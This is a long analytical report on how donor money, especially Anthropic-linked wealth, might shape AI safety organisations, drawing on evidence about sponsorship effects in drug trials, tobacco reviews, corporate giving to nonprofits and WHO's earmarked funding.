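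The prospect of funding can influence people before a donor has given anything. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), a member of the effective altruism movement describes hearing daily about the coming Anthropic money and worries that it is already corrupting how they respond to choices. The writer thinks Anthropic is a legitimate company and very different from FTX, but feels some of the same pressures returning. If this is common, a study that compares grantees before and after their first grant will miss part of the effect, because some will have changed their behavior while hoping for a grant.

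People who work for a funder may also hold back. A critic said that Moskovitz's decisions had made Coefficient's staff more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that there was a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and offered to try to reduce it.

Coefficient staff and grantees have also criticised AI companies in public, and Muehlhauser posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. He corrected it after a reader noticed that some entries came from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Coefficient had never funded. The remaining entries refute the idea that Coefficient's money buys silence about AI companies. But Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, and it can't show how much criticism people kept to themselves. It also covers only criticism of companies, and Muehlhauser's critic in the same thread suspected that criticising Moskovitz would be riskier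 for a grantee.

If staff changed their work because they anticipated a donor's reaction, the evidence would be in private documents, such as a draft with a harsher conclusion than the published version, or minutes that record why a group dropped a project. Such documents would often have an innocent explanation too, since editors soften drafts for many reasons.

### Careers between funders, grantees and companies

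AI safety is a small field, and people often move between its funders and the companies those funders worry about. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

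Someone who may want a job at a company has a reason not to antagonise it, and someone with friends there may find its arguments more persuasive than a stranger would. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict of interest policy that many of its team members belong to, or have close personal ties with, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. It adds that these ties give staff useful knowledge as well as creating conflicts.

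*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants. Its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence goes too far, since Coefficient's policy covers gains for family members and other close relations. But such a policy works best on ties that people can identify. It can do little about a grantmaker who has adopted a former colleague's opinion out of respect for their judgement and no longer notices where it came from.

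If career prospects biased people's judgement, those who later joined a company might have started to treat it more gently a year or two before they moved. But they might instead have already grown more sympathetic to the company and applied for that reason. The dates of their applications would help show which came first, but only they and their employers have those dates.

Employees who are paid in shares also have a direct financial interest in the company. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one holder of Anthropic equity says the equity matters only a tiny amount, but concedes that readers may not believe this. Another commenter thinks it is more important for Carlsmith to refuse shares, because he may one day need to be visibly free of conflicts. A third points out that a warning about AI might be more credible from someone with money to lose. That is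 true, but reassurance from the same person would be less credible.

### Agreement that came before the money

Much of the field's agreement with its donors arose independently of their money. Muehlhauser says he has believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, humanity will probably die or lose its power. In 2011, according to Smith, Moskovitz and Tuna launched the organisation that later became Coefficient. Muehlhauser's salary there cannot have led him to this view, though it may have affected his later opinions.

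A dated record of this kind is the best sign that someone's belief came before the funding, and many people in AI safety could probably produce one, because they had argued in public for years before donors took an interest. The record doesn't rule out later influence, since a person can reach a view freely and then find it hard to give up once their income depends on it. The sign of that would be new evidence that changes the minds of people outside the funder's circle but not those inside it.

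### The argument that the loop is closing

An essay posted on an online discussion board in March 2026, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises, joins several of these mechanisms into one causal chain:

1. Effective altruism identified AI safety as a top cause.
2. This drew people from the movement into AI companies.
3. Some of the companies, above all Anthropic, became enormously valuable and made these employees rich.
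4. The employees give their money away through advisers and funds that the movement built.
5. The money reaches the organisations that evaluate and oversee the same companies.
6. Organisations whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business receive more of it than those that want the company to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority.

The essay calls the result a Moloch, its readers' name for a trap in which everyone acts sensibly but the outcome is one nobody chose. Its author admits that the label fits loosely, since a Moloch normally involves competition and this community is cooperative. One reader rejected the label, arguing that Anthropic is choosing to build its models and nothing forces it to. The author replied that the worry about oversight is the same either way.

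The author says the weakest step in the argument is the move from many donors' separate preferences to "structural capture". A community might simply be funding what it believes in. The author answers that capture begins once dependence weakens a group's capacity to publish findings that threaten the donor, even if it never needs to publish any. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe a capacity that goes unused. It also defines capture very broadly, almost as broadly as a conflict of interest. The argument gives good reason to expect widespread conflicts of interest, but it does not show that any organisation has lost its independence.

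The chain also assumes that Anthropic's thousands of employees will give in broadly similar ways. The author expects some of them to fund the company's critics, but thinks that shared colleagues, advisers and financial interests will make their giving similar enough to matter. A commenter added that Anthropic had attracted believers in its approach from the start, which may matter more than any change in their views after they joined. The author accepted the point. Attracting like-minded employees makes similar giving more likely but weakens the claim that money is the cause, because these donors would have agreed with one another even if their shares had become worthless.

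Jaan Tallinn's giving doesn't fit the sixth step well. Although he has invested in Anthropic, his Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported PauseAI US, which wants a treaty banning the development of AI beyond human ability until it can be made safe. The fund also backed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress to license advanced AI. One donor's grants are weak evidence of how thousands of employees would give, but they show that owning AI shares doesn't determine which groups a donor funds.

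To its credit, the essay offers predictions that could fail. Within five years, its author expects to see the following if the concern is justified:

- Money from Anthropic equity supplies more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI grow more slowly than the field's funding as a whole.
- The evaluator METR grows more slowly than evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

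The author would admit being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The 40% threshold is easy to reach. If other funding stays at the $450–750 million a year implied by Coefficient's estimate for 2024, Anthropic money would pass 40% at $300–500 million a year. Even $500 million is about 1.3% of the founders' pledge, which Transformer estimated at $37.8 billion in March 2026. Passing the threshold would show how exposed the field is to one company's shares, but not whether anyone's work had changed. Anyone applying the threshold would also have to decide whether the Anthropic stakes of Moskovitz and Tallinn count towards the total.

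Slower growth among groups that want binding limits would be more informative, but it could have other causes. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. A former employee blamed both the funders, for setting too high a bar for advocacy, and the group itself, for rushed hiring and internal disagreements. Donors get no charitable tax deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4), and many foundations avoid making them, so lobbying groups may grow slowly regardless of what their donors own. It would be fairer to compare groups that lobby for binding limits with groups that lobby for milder measures. The author also admits that METR could thrive or struggle for reasons specific to it.

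### Telling influence from agreement

Suppose that 80% of the groups funded by one donor prefer voluntary standards to binding law, compared with 50% of other groups. These figures are invented, but a critic of AI money would expect a gap like this. If 80% of the funded groups already held this view before their first grant, the donor chose groups that agreed. If only 50% did, some groups changed their minds afterwards, and the funding may be why.

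If a group's views change after it receives a grant, the grant may not be the cause, because events also change minds. A bad law or a reassuring test result might have moved everyone, so a study would need to compare the group with similar groups that did not receive the grant over the same years. Its record of their views would also need to start before anyone expected the money. For Anthropic's fortune, that means collecting what people wrote several years ago, when few of them could have expected a donation.

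Researchers could also test donors' influence by studying sudden changes in funding that had nothing to do with grantees' opinions. Many organisations lost money when FTX collapsed because of its founder's fraud, and others lost it when Good Ventures withdrew because its donors had limited energy. Researchers could check whether the groups that lost the most changed their topics or conclusions more than similar groups that lost little. Large swings in the value of Anthropic's shares may provide more cases.

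For a third comparison, researchers could use a funder's own records to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference between them would suggest that the grant had an effect. This method works only if the funder scored the applications. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, himself an unsuccessful applicant, complained that AI safety funders apply no formal criteria to most proposals on AI governance. If he is right, researchers may have no cutoff to use.

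Most of the remaining evidence is private. Published grants and papers don't show which applications funders rejected, which projects were abandoned, or which applications people never wrote. Funders could share rejected applications with researchers in confidence. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had dropped or softened any work with a funder in mind, and compare their answers with those of people whose donors own no AI shares.

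Even a perfect study of whether groups changed their opinions would miss the effect in the first illustration, where the field shifted by 14 points although every group kept its opinions. To detect that effect, someone would have to record which groups applied, which received money, which closed, and what each believed at the start.

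## What has been measured about sponsors' influence on research and advocacy?

Records of who applied for money and what they believed beforehand are rare, so most researchers have settled for comparing work that a sponsor funded with similar work it did not fund. Medicine has hundreds of these comparisons, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, because clinical trial reports usually list their funding and the trials are often similar enough to compare.

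### Drug and device trials

In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled many of these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues. The review covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

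| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | Not stated |

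If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether treatments were assigned at random. They did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment). Whatever favours the sponsor must therefore lie outside these checks, and one likely source is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be flawless and still not show whether the drug is better than a competitor's. Similarly, an AI evaluator could report accurate scores and still favour a developer by testing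 only for dangers the developer already handles well.

Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is stronger than their evidence allows because sponsors weren't assigned to trials at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, while public funders take on more doubtful ones. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if everyone involved acted honestly. This explanation doesn't work as well for the last row of the table, because choosing promising drugs wouldn't explain why authors write conclusions that depart from their own results. But that row is based on six papers, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1.

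A more recent sample has the same weakness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. A favourable result was therefore 1.15 times as likely when industry was the only funder, but the paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which could be misread as nearly three times the chance. Doctors may cite successful trials more often than failures, which would help explain why both percentages are high.

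### Tobacco

Studies of literature reviews avoid one of these problems, the possibility that a sponsor has a better drug to test, because all the reviewers draw on much the same published evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. About three quarters of the 106 reviews didn't disclose their funding.

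The BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* described industry-linked reviews as 88 times more likely to reach this conclusion. But 88 is another odds ratio, and industry-linked reviews reached the conclusion about seven times as often as other reviews (94% against 13%). That is still a far larger difference than any in the Cochrane review.

Some of the gap must come from the companies' choice of authors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the industry's lawyers looked for academics with sympathetic research, to fund work that made the link between smoking and lung cancer seem uncertain. A scientist who already doubted the danger could take the money and write an honest review, but readers would still be misled if they took a collection of such reviews as a fair sample of expert opinion.

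*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares drafts of a single review from before and after its sponsor, the cigarette company Philip Morris, commented. The conclusions about second-hand smoke changed between drafts. Because the review and sponsor stayed the same, differences between industry scientists and other scientists can't explain the change, and the company's comments are by far the most likely explanation. The paper rejects the usual defence of such funding, that academic authors keep final approval of what they publish. This evidence covers only one review.

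Tobacco is also an extreme case, because the European Environment Agency describes the industry's primary motive as generating controversy about the health risks of its products. A donor who wants a true answer but owns shares whose value could depend on it would presumably have a much smaller effect.

### Which questions sponsors pay for

In a review that the University of Sydney (2018) announced, Alice Fabbri and colleagues gathered 36 studies of how companies influence research agendas in different fields:

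- 19 compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that it can sell.
- Seven used internal company documents, which showed companies promoting topics that supported their legal and policy positions.
- Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their choice of topic.

One study of research projects sponsored by the food industry found that 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Food companies have an obvious reason to prefer the first subject, but the percentages don't show what the same researchers would have studied with other funding, or whether public funders made up for the neglect of processed food.

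Without that comparison, the 19 studies of topics can't establish agenda capture, in which a donor's priorities displace those that an institution or its members would otherwise have set. The studies are snapshots, so they can't show whether sponsored research displaced other work or added to it. If a company pays for 20 extra studies of exercise and nobody drops a study of food, the balance of the literature shifts without displacing any research.

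Internal documents can help researchers establish how a sponsor influences research, because they record why it refused proposals. In 1986 the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted of more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 resulting papers. Many of those papers may have been sound, but Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of the Council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and that the people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous.

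### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

The strongest statistical evidence on advocacy comes from US regulation. Federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before adopting it. Companies and nonprofits both comment, and an agency may trust nonprofits more because they seem to have nothing to gain.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested whether a nonprofit behaves differently after a company's foundation gives it money. They matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax data on grants from foundations linked to large American companies. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received such a grant and commented on at least one rule.

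Bertrand and colleagues began with co-commenting, their term for a company and a nonprofit commenting on the same rule in the same year. Comparing funded pairs with unfunded ones would prove little, because a drug company and the medical charities it gives to both comment on medical rules whether or not the company has recently given money. The researchers therefore compared each pair with itself, asking whether co-commenting was more common when the company had made a gift in that year or the year before than at other times. Any lasting feature of the two organisations, such as a shared interest in medicine, is the same in both sets of years and can't explain a difference between them.

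The comparison had four versions, each stricter than the one before. Across all possible pairs and years, the co-commenting rate was 0.175%.

| What the comparison allows for | Extra co-commenting with a recent gift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The year only | 1.17 |
| Also how active each company and each nonprofit usually is | 0.73 |
| The year, and everything lasting about the particular pair | 0.13 |
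| Also how active each company and each nonprofit was in that particular year | 0.08 |

The difference in the first row shrinks by nearly nine tenths by the third. Presumably most of it reflected companies giving to groups that already shared their interests, a possibility that the drug and tobacco comparisons can't rule out. But the method also removes some real influence. If a donor gives to the same group every year, there are no years without a gift for comparison, so any effect the donor has looks like a lasting feature of the pair. Many AI safety groups have had the same main funder for most of their existence, so they would provide little evidence in a study of this kind.

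Bertrand and colleagues describe the third row as a 76% increase, because 0.133 percentage points is 76% of the average co-comment rate, 0.175%. Most of the pairs in that average never exchanged money. Pairs with a recent gift co-comment about 1.3% of the time, so the same effect raises their rate by roughly a tenth. The effect remains in the strictest version, but it would seem smaller to a typical grantee than the 76% figure suggests.

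In the strictest version of the test, gifts made before a comment were associated with co-commenting, but gifts made the year after were not. Later gifts should also have shown the association if a company and a nonprofit were simply growing closer, or if companies rewarded helpful comments afterwards.

The evidence doesn't rule out that a company sees a rule coming, finds a nonprofit that already shares its view, and gives at that moment. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", as opposed to "comments for sale", in which the nonprofit changes what it is willing to argue. They point out that even facilitation can mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the gift, because the company has funded only groups that agree with it. The nonprofit might also have commented without the gift.

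To tell these apart, the researchers measured how similar the wording of the two comments was. When there had been a recent gift, a pair's comments were 6.1% of a standard deviation more alike than usual for that pair. The effect is small and its margin of error is wide, from just below zero to about 13%. Gifts made after the comments were less strongly associated with similarity, but when the researchers tested both kinds of gift together, they generally couldn't distinguish either association from zero.

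Two comments can also use the same words to argue opposite sides, so the researchers compared how negative the language in each comment was and found no relationship with gifts. This makes it unlikely that grantees were systematically opposing their donors, but it doesn't show that they moved towards their donors' positions. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that gifts affect whether a nonprofit joins a debate than that they change its opinion.

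Regulators seem to pay more attention to a company's comment on a rule when one of its recent grantees also comments. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to these companies' comments than to those of other companies that commented on the same rule. The comparison can't account for every private meeting or phone call, but controlling for what each company spent on lobbying the agency barely changed the estimate.

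Individual cases provide more direct evidence that sponsors buy comments from the groups they fund. Several grantees of an Ohio power company submitted testimony in favour of a bailout for a bankrupt utility, and the files' metadata showed that the utility's lobbyist had created them. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights group, lost its funding from Peabody Coal after criticising coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Such cases prove that this happens, but they are little help in estimating how often, because people found them by looking for abuses.

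Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what companies contribute through their political action committees. The estimate concerns donors' motives, so it can't show what recipients did with the money.

*Hall of Mirrors* also reports that nonprofits devoted to research or policy, such as think tanks, commented more than average, but gifts seemed to make less difference to whether they did so. Bertrand and colleagues describe the finding as marginally significant at best. If it is real, such groups may be harder to influence than a local charity, or they may comment on everything in their field regardless of who funds them.

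### Technology companies and AI researchers

Research on funding in AI has mostly counted financial ties and has rarely tested their effects. Abdalla and Abdalla identified 49 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto who had published at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. When they also counted past jobs at such companies and support from them during graduate training, the number rose to 32.

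The funding of the other 16 professors was unknown, so the true share with direct grants could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The four universities are also among the richest and most sought-after in the field. Among professors working on AI in general whose funding was known, 48 out of 83 (also 58%) had received direct grants, so the figure for ethicists isn't evidence that companies singled them out.

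Abdalla and Abdalla's count doesn't fully support their claim that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", because a single award from years ago is enough to put someone in the 58%. They acknowledge that they can't prove any company intended to influence academics. Internal documents released through lawsuits showed what tobacco companies intended, but no lawsuit had produced such documents about technology companies' dealings with universities. Most importantly, they didn't measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

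When the Campaign for Accountability criticised Google, the company questioned the work because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group. Google's objection relied on the premise that funders can influence the work they support.

Hagendorff and Meding found almost no conflict-of-interest statements in the machine learning papers they searched. They also found that, from 2015 to 2019, the share of papers with both academic and company authors grew by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share by academics alone fell by 2.9. There was no clear trend in how often these purely academic papers included an acknowledgment of a company. On average, companies published on fashionable topics about two years earlier than universities did. Companies may be setting the agenda, or they may just hire people who are quick to see what will matter.

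Company papers discussed social impact no less often than academic ones, though someone worried about industry influence might have predicted the opposite. But a search for set terms can't distinguish serious criticism from a sentence of good intentions. Hagendorff and Meding also sorted the papers roughly. They counted the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre, as industry, although Abdalla and Abdalla say that governments supply most of its money and companies about a third.

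All these counts are out of date. They end in 2019 or 2020, when Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI was one of the lesser-known of the 14 companies on Abdalla and Abdalla's list. The money in the field then came from advertising, software and chips, and mostly went to universities.

### When the donor is a shareholder

Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies that pay for work on their own products or on rules that affect them. The most important donors to AI safety are people and foundations that hold shares in AI companies, and they differ from these companies in several ways.

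Findings that favour the donor are harder to identify in AI policy research than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work, so a researcher can sort trials into favourable and unfavourable without knowing the sponsor's beliefs. A strict licensing law might cost Anthropic money by delaying its next model, or it might protect the company from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. Anyone studying the influence of Anthropic's shareholders would have to decide in advance which policies serve a donor's financial interest, and reasonable people would disagree about which ones do.

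Gifts from individuals are also harder to trace. Bertrand and colleagues had to leave out large donations by company executives for this reason, although these are the part of corporate philanthropy most like the coming gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff. They suspected that a company with something to hide would give this way, in which case their estimates would miss the worst cases.

In medicine, researchers can compare industry-funded trials with thousands that had no industry money. A similar comparison is harder in AI safety, where one couple has supplied a large share of philanthropic funding. Groups without that money may be newer, smaller or more radical than those with it, and any of these traits could explain a difference in their views.

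The findings that sponsors influence which topics get studied are the most likely to apply to AI safety and policy work, because they require only that donors fund what interests them. Good Ventures, a philanthropic donor, has already affected which questions a think tank could afford to study by withdrawing from research on invertebrates. The findings that sponsors influence conclusions are less certain to apply. They are strongest where a company had a product to defend, and even there, an unknown part of the effect comes from sponsors choosing researchers who were already sympathetic.

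None of these studies measures whether philanthropic funding changes anyone's position on AI policy, so neither Cochrane's 1.27 nor the 76% from *Hall of Mirrors* estimates how far AI donors sway their grantees. Researchers could try the same method on AI groups' comments to regulators, using the grants that private foundations list on their tax returns, though this would miss gifts made through donor-advised funds.

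## What happened when the World Health Organization came to depend on earmarked gifts?

The research on corporate sponsors does not settle whether a donor's money displaces work that an institution would otherwise have done. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, is a useful case for studying this question because control of most of its spending has shifted from its members collectively to individual donors.

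Under its constitution, WHO is "the directing and coordinating authority on international health work". Each member state has one vote in the World Health Assembly, which votes on WHO's programme and budget. Member states also pay compulsory dues, known as assessed contributions, which WHO can spend as it decides. The dues depend largely on a country's wealth, so for 2022–23 the United States owed $219.3 million and Belize $9,970. The rest of WHO's income comes from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations, companies and other bodies. Most of these gifts are earmarked, meaning WHO may spend them only on purposes the donor names.

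### How the dues fell behind

In the 1970s dues supplied three quarters of WHO's revenue, according to *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023). In the early 1980s the Assembly froze them in real terms, so they rose only with inflation. In 1993 it also stopped adjusting them for inflation, so their real value fell every year as prices rose, without anyone having to vote for a cut. At 2.5% inflation, for example, a fixed sum loses almost half its buying power in 25 years.

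Voluntary contributions had overtaken dues by the early 1990s. The first freeze didn't shrink the dues in real terms, so the contributions, which had started at about a third of the dues, must have roughly tripled to catch up. The second freeze then reduced the dues' real value. Since 2000 WHO has relied on voluntary contributions for most of its budget, and for several years dues made up less than a fifth of its financing.

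Both freezes were in place by the time the Gates Foundation was created in 2000. Critics often blame the foundation for WHO's dependence on donors, and its money may have made it easier for governments to keep dues low, but it can't have caused the original decision.

### How much of the money carries conditions

Iwunna and colleagues used WHO's published accounts to work out how flexible its income was between 2010 and 2021. They divided voluntary contributions into three kinds: core gifts, which WHO can spend on any part of its programme; thematic gifts, which it can spend on a broad subject such as universal health coverage; and specified gifts, which it can spend only on the projects or programmes the donor chose. WHO budgets for two years at a time.

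| | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary share of the programme budget | 75% | 88% |
| Specified gifts | $2,649 million | $6,224 million |
| Thematic gifts | $14 million | $480 million |
| Core gifts | $235 million | $285 million |
| Specified gifts as a share of all voluntary contributions | 91% | 89% |

Donors were about as strict at the end of the decade as at the start, attaching tight conditions to about nine tenths of their gifts, but the gifts grew while the dues stayed at their mid-1990s level. The nine-tenths figure is an estimate, because WHO changed its categories during the period and Iwunna and colleagues counted every gift that was neither core nor thematic as specified.

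The COVID-19 pandemic also contributed to the rise to 88%. The Assembly had approved a budget of $5.8 billion for 2020–21, but WHO received about $8 billion. Dues of roughly $957 million were 12% of the money received and 16% of the approved budget, and WHO (2025) uses the second figure. Without the pandemic money, the voluntary share would have been about 84%.

That windfall of $2.2 billion came with little freedom over how to spend it. Most went to emergencies and polio, and none went to WHO's base programmes, which cover its core work in countries and at headquarters. Donors had good reason to fund emergency work during a pandemic, but WHO could not have moved the money elsewhere if it had disagreed with them.

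Earmarking also creates paperwork. WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021, and its staff spend a growing amount of time dealing with donors. Flexible income has to cover much of the projects' shared costs, such as pay for the people who run them.

Most of this money came from governments. Member states gave more in voluntary contributions than any other type of donor throughout the decade, while the share from philanthropies fell from 24% in 2016 to 17% in 2020. Drug companies and their foundations supplied under 2%, but that came to $51.8 million in 2016, more than the combined gifts of the member states in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Central Asia and Eastern Europe. If gifts bring influence, most of WHO's members can gain very little that way, although they hold most of the votes.

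### What the Gates Foundation paid for

The Gates Foundation was WHO's second-largest funder in recent years, after the United States, and supplied 9.5% of its revenue between 2010 and 2023. *Who's leading WHO?* (2025), by Riddhi Thakrar and Jonathan Kennedy, who also worked on the study of WHO's accounts, examines what the foundation's grants were for. It identified 640 grants between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion, according to BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio*. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, gives more detailed sums in *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

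| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Share of the $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | More than 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | Almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | More than 50% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | $70.7 million | 1.3% |
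| Cervical cancer | $58.5 million | 1.1% |
| Smoking | $51.8 million | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

The rows overlap, since a grant for polio vaccine belongs in the first three. Kennedy and Thakrar point out that non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and diabetes, cause 74% of deaths worldwide but received less than 1% of the Gates Foundation's money. They argue that when the foundation and WHO's other big donors neglect a subject, it becomes a "pocket of poverty" in the budget.

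Kennedy and Thakrar classified the grants using the foundation's online records, coding each grant by the disease, health issue and activity it was meant to support. Gates Foundation's *World Health Organization* (2026) is a recent example of such a record. It lists a grant of $8 million over 12 months, close to the average size in the study, with "Polio" as its topic and one sentence about special efforts in places where the virus persists. An earlier poster by the same pair, *The Gates Foundation's grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022*, applied the method to 535 grants and found nearly the same shares, 59.3% for polio and 83.3% for infectious diseases. It also reports that all the grants were earmarked.

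Short grant descriptions leave room for judgement. In an earlier study of the foundation's grants, McCoy and colleagues (2009) sometimes had to make "an educated guess" about a grant's purpose, and they could record only what the foundation had promised, not what recipients spent. Anyone using similar records is likely to have both problems. The figure for non-communicable diseases is especially sensitive to definitions. One per cent of $5.5 billion is $55 million, and the grants for cervical cancer alone come to more than that, so the count must leave out at least some of them, presumably because they paid for a vaccine against the virus that causes the cancer. Grants for cervical cancer and smoking together would make up 2% of the total, which is still far below the 74% of deaths attributed to non-communicable diseases.

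An ideal WHO budget wouldn't be proportional to deaths, however, because some work costs more. A vaccination campaign needs vaccine, transport and thousands of workers, while much of what an international agency can do about smoking or diabetes is give advice and set standards. But it would be hard to justify 0.7% for health systems by differences in cost, because clinics and trained staff are expensive too.

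### What would WHO have done without the money?

Kennedy and Thakrar's totals show what one donor wanted to pay for, but not what WHO would have done if the foundation had given nothing or had given the same sum without conditions. Suppose, for example, that an agency has $100 million of flexible money and plans to spend $20 million on polio and $80 million on everything else. A donor then offers $50 million for polio only.

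| What the agency does with its own $100 million | Total for polio | Total for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan | $70 million | $80 million |
| Moves its own polio money to other work | $50 million | $100 million |
| Adds $10 million to help run the donor's projects | $80 million | $70 million |

A researcher who coded the donor's grants would record $50 million for polio and nothing for other work in all three cases. If the agency keeps to its plan, the share of its budget for other work falls from 80% to 53%, though no other programme loses money. If it moves its own polio money to other work, the gift in effect pays for that work. Agenda capture happens only in the last case.

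WHO's staff time and its 1,300 agreements suggest that the last case occurs to some extent, since flexible money must pay for part of the work of managing earmarked projects. Nobody seems to have measured how much. To find out, researchers would need to track how WHO spent its dues and core gifts as earmarked money for a subject rose or fell.

*Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* examined $332 billion of disease-specific development aid from 2000 to 2022 and found that 2.5% went to non-communicable diseases, so donors in general neglect these diseases almost as much as the Gates Foundation does. If governments had replaced the foundation's grants with their own earmarked ones, WHO would probably have had little more for heart disease, though it might well have had less for polio. The foundation is therefore more responsible for the strong emphasis on polio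 than for the neglect of chronic illness.

The grant totals also leave out indirect influence. The foundation funds Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries and also gives money to WHO, and it supports groups that press governments on health policy.

### Polio money and the work that came to rely on it

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative began in 1988 as a partnership between WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF, the service club Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Gates Foundation and Gavi joined later. Rutter, Hinman and colleagues, most of whom worked for these partners, reported in *Transition Planning For After Polio Eradication* (2017) that the initiative was by then spending $1 billion a year and had thousands of staff and millions of volunteers. In 2022 and 2023 the Gates Foundation supplied 56.5% of WHO's own funding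 for polio eradication.

Polio workers do much more than vaccinate against polio. To find the last cases, the initiative set up laboratories and teams to look for signs of the disease, often in places where the government had few health workers. The same people could also look for measles, help with routine vaccinations or respond to other outbreaks, and local health services came to rely on them.

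*Polio health economics*, a study that itself had Gates funding, cites a 2017 report by the board that monitors the move away from polio money. According to the report, between 25% and 50% of staff paid by the polio initiative spent time on other work, and about 95% of the initiative's assets were in the 16 countries whose health systems the board thought most likely to collapse without the money. In 2021 the board said that the initiative was also subsidising logistics, data, finance and administration, and that many countries in Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia had become "heavily reliant" on it.

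These findings mean that the totals in the grants study may understate support for general health services. If a polio grant pays a nurse's salary, the whole salary counts as polio spending, even if she spends half her week on measles. If 5% of the foundation's $3.2 billion for polio supported general health services in this way, that would be $160 million, more than four times the sum it gave WHO explicitly for health systems. In its reply to the study, WHO also said that capacity built for one disease can help with others.

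But the wider use of polio money also made the dependence worse, because the grants were for a purpose meant to end. Once polio is eradicated, donors will have no reason to keep funding the effort, but countries will still need the laboratories, outbreak teams and measles vaccinations, and someone will still have to watch for the virus's return. A government that wants to keep all this will have to pay salaries it never budgeted for, and the countries that rely most on the initiative are among those least able to afford them.

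In May 2017 WHO's members, meeting as the World Health Assembly, noted "with great concern" how far the organisation relied on polio funding. They asked the director-general for a plan to protect WHO's main assets as that funding declined. Five years later an evaluation of the plan found that fragmented and unpredictable funding was still a major obstacle. According to the evaluation, success depended largely on flexible money, which earmarking had made scarce.

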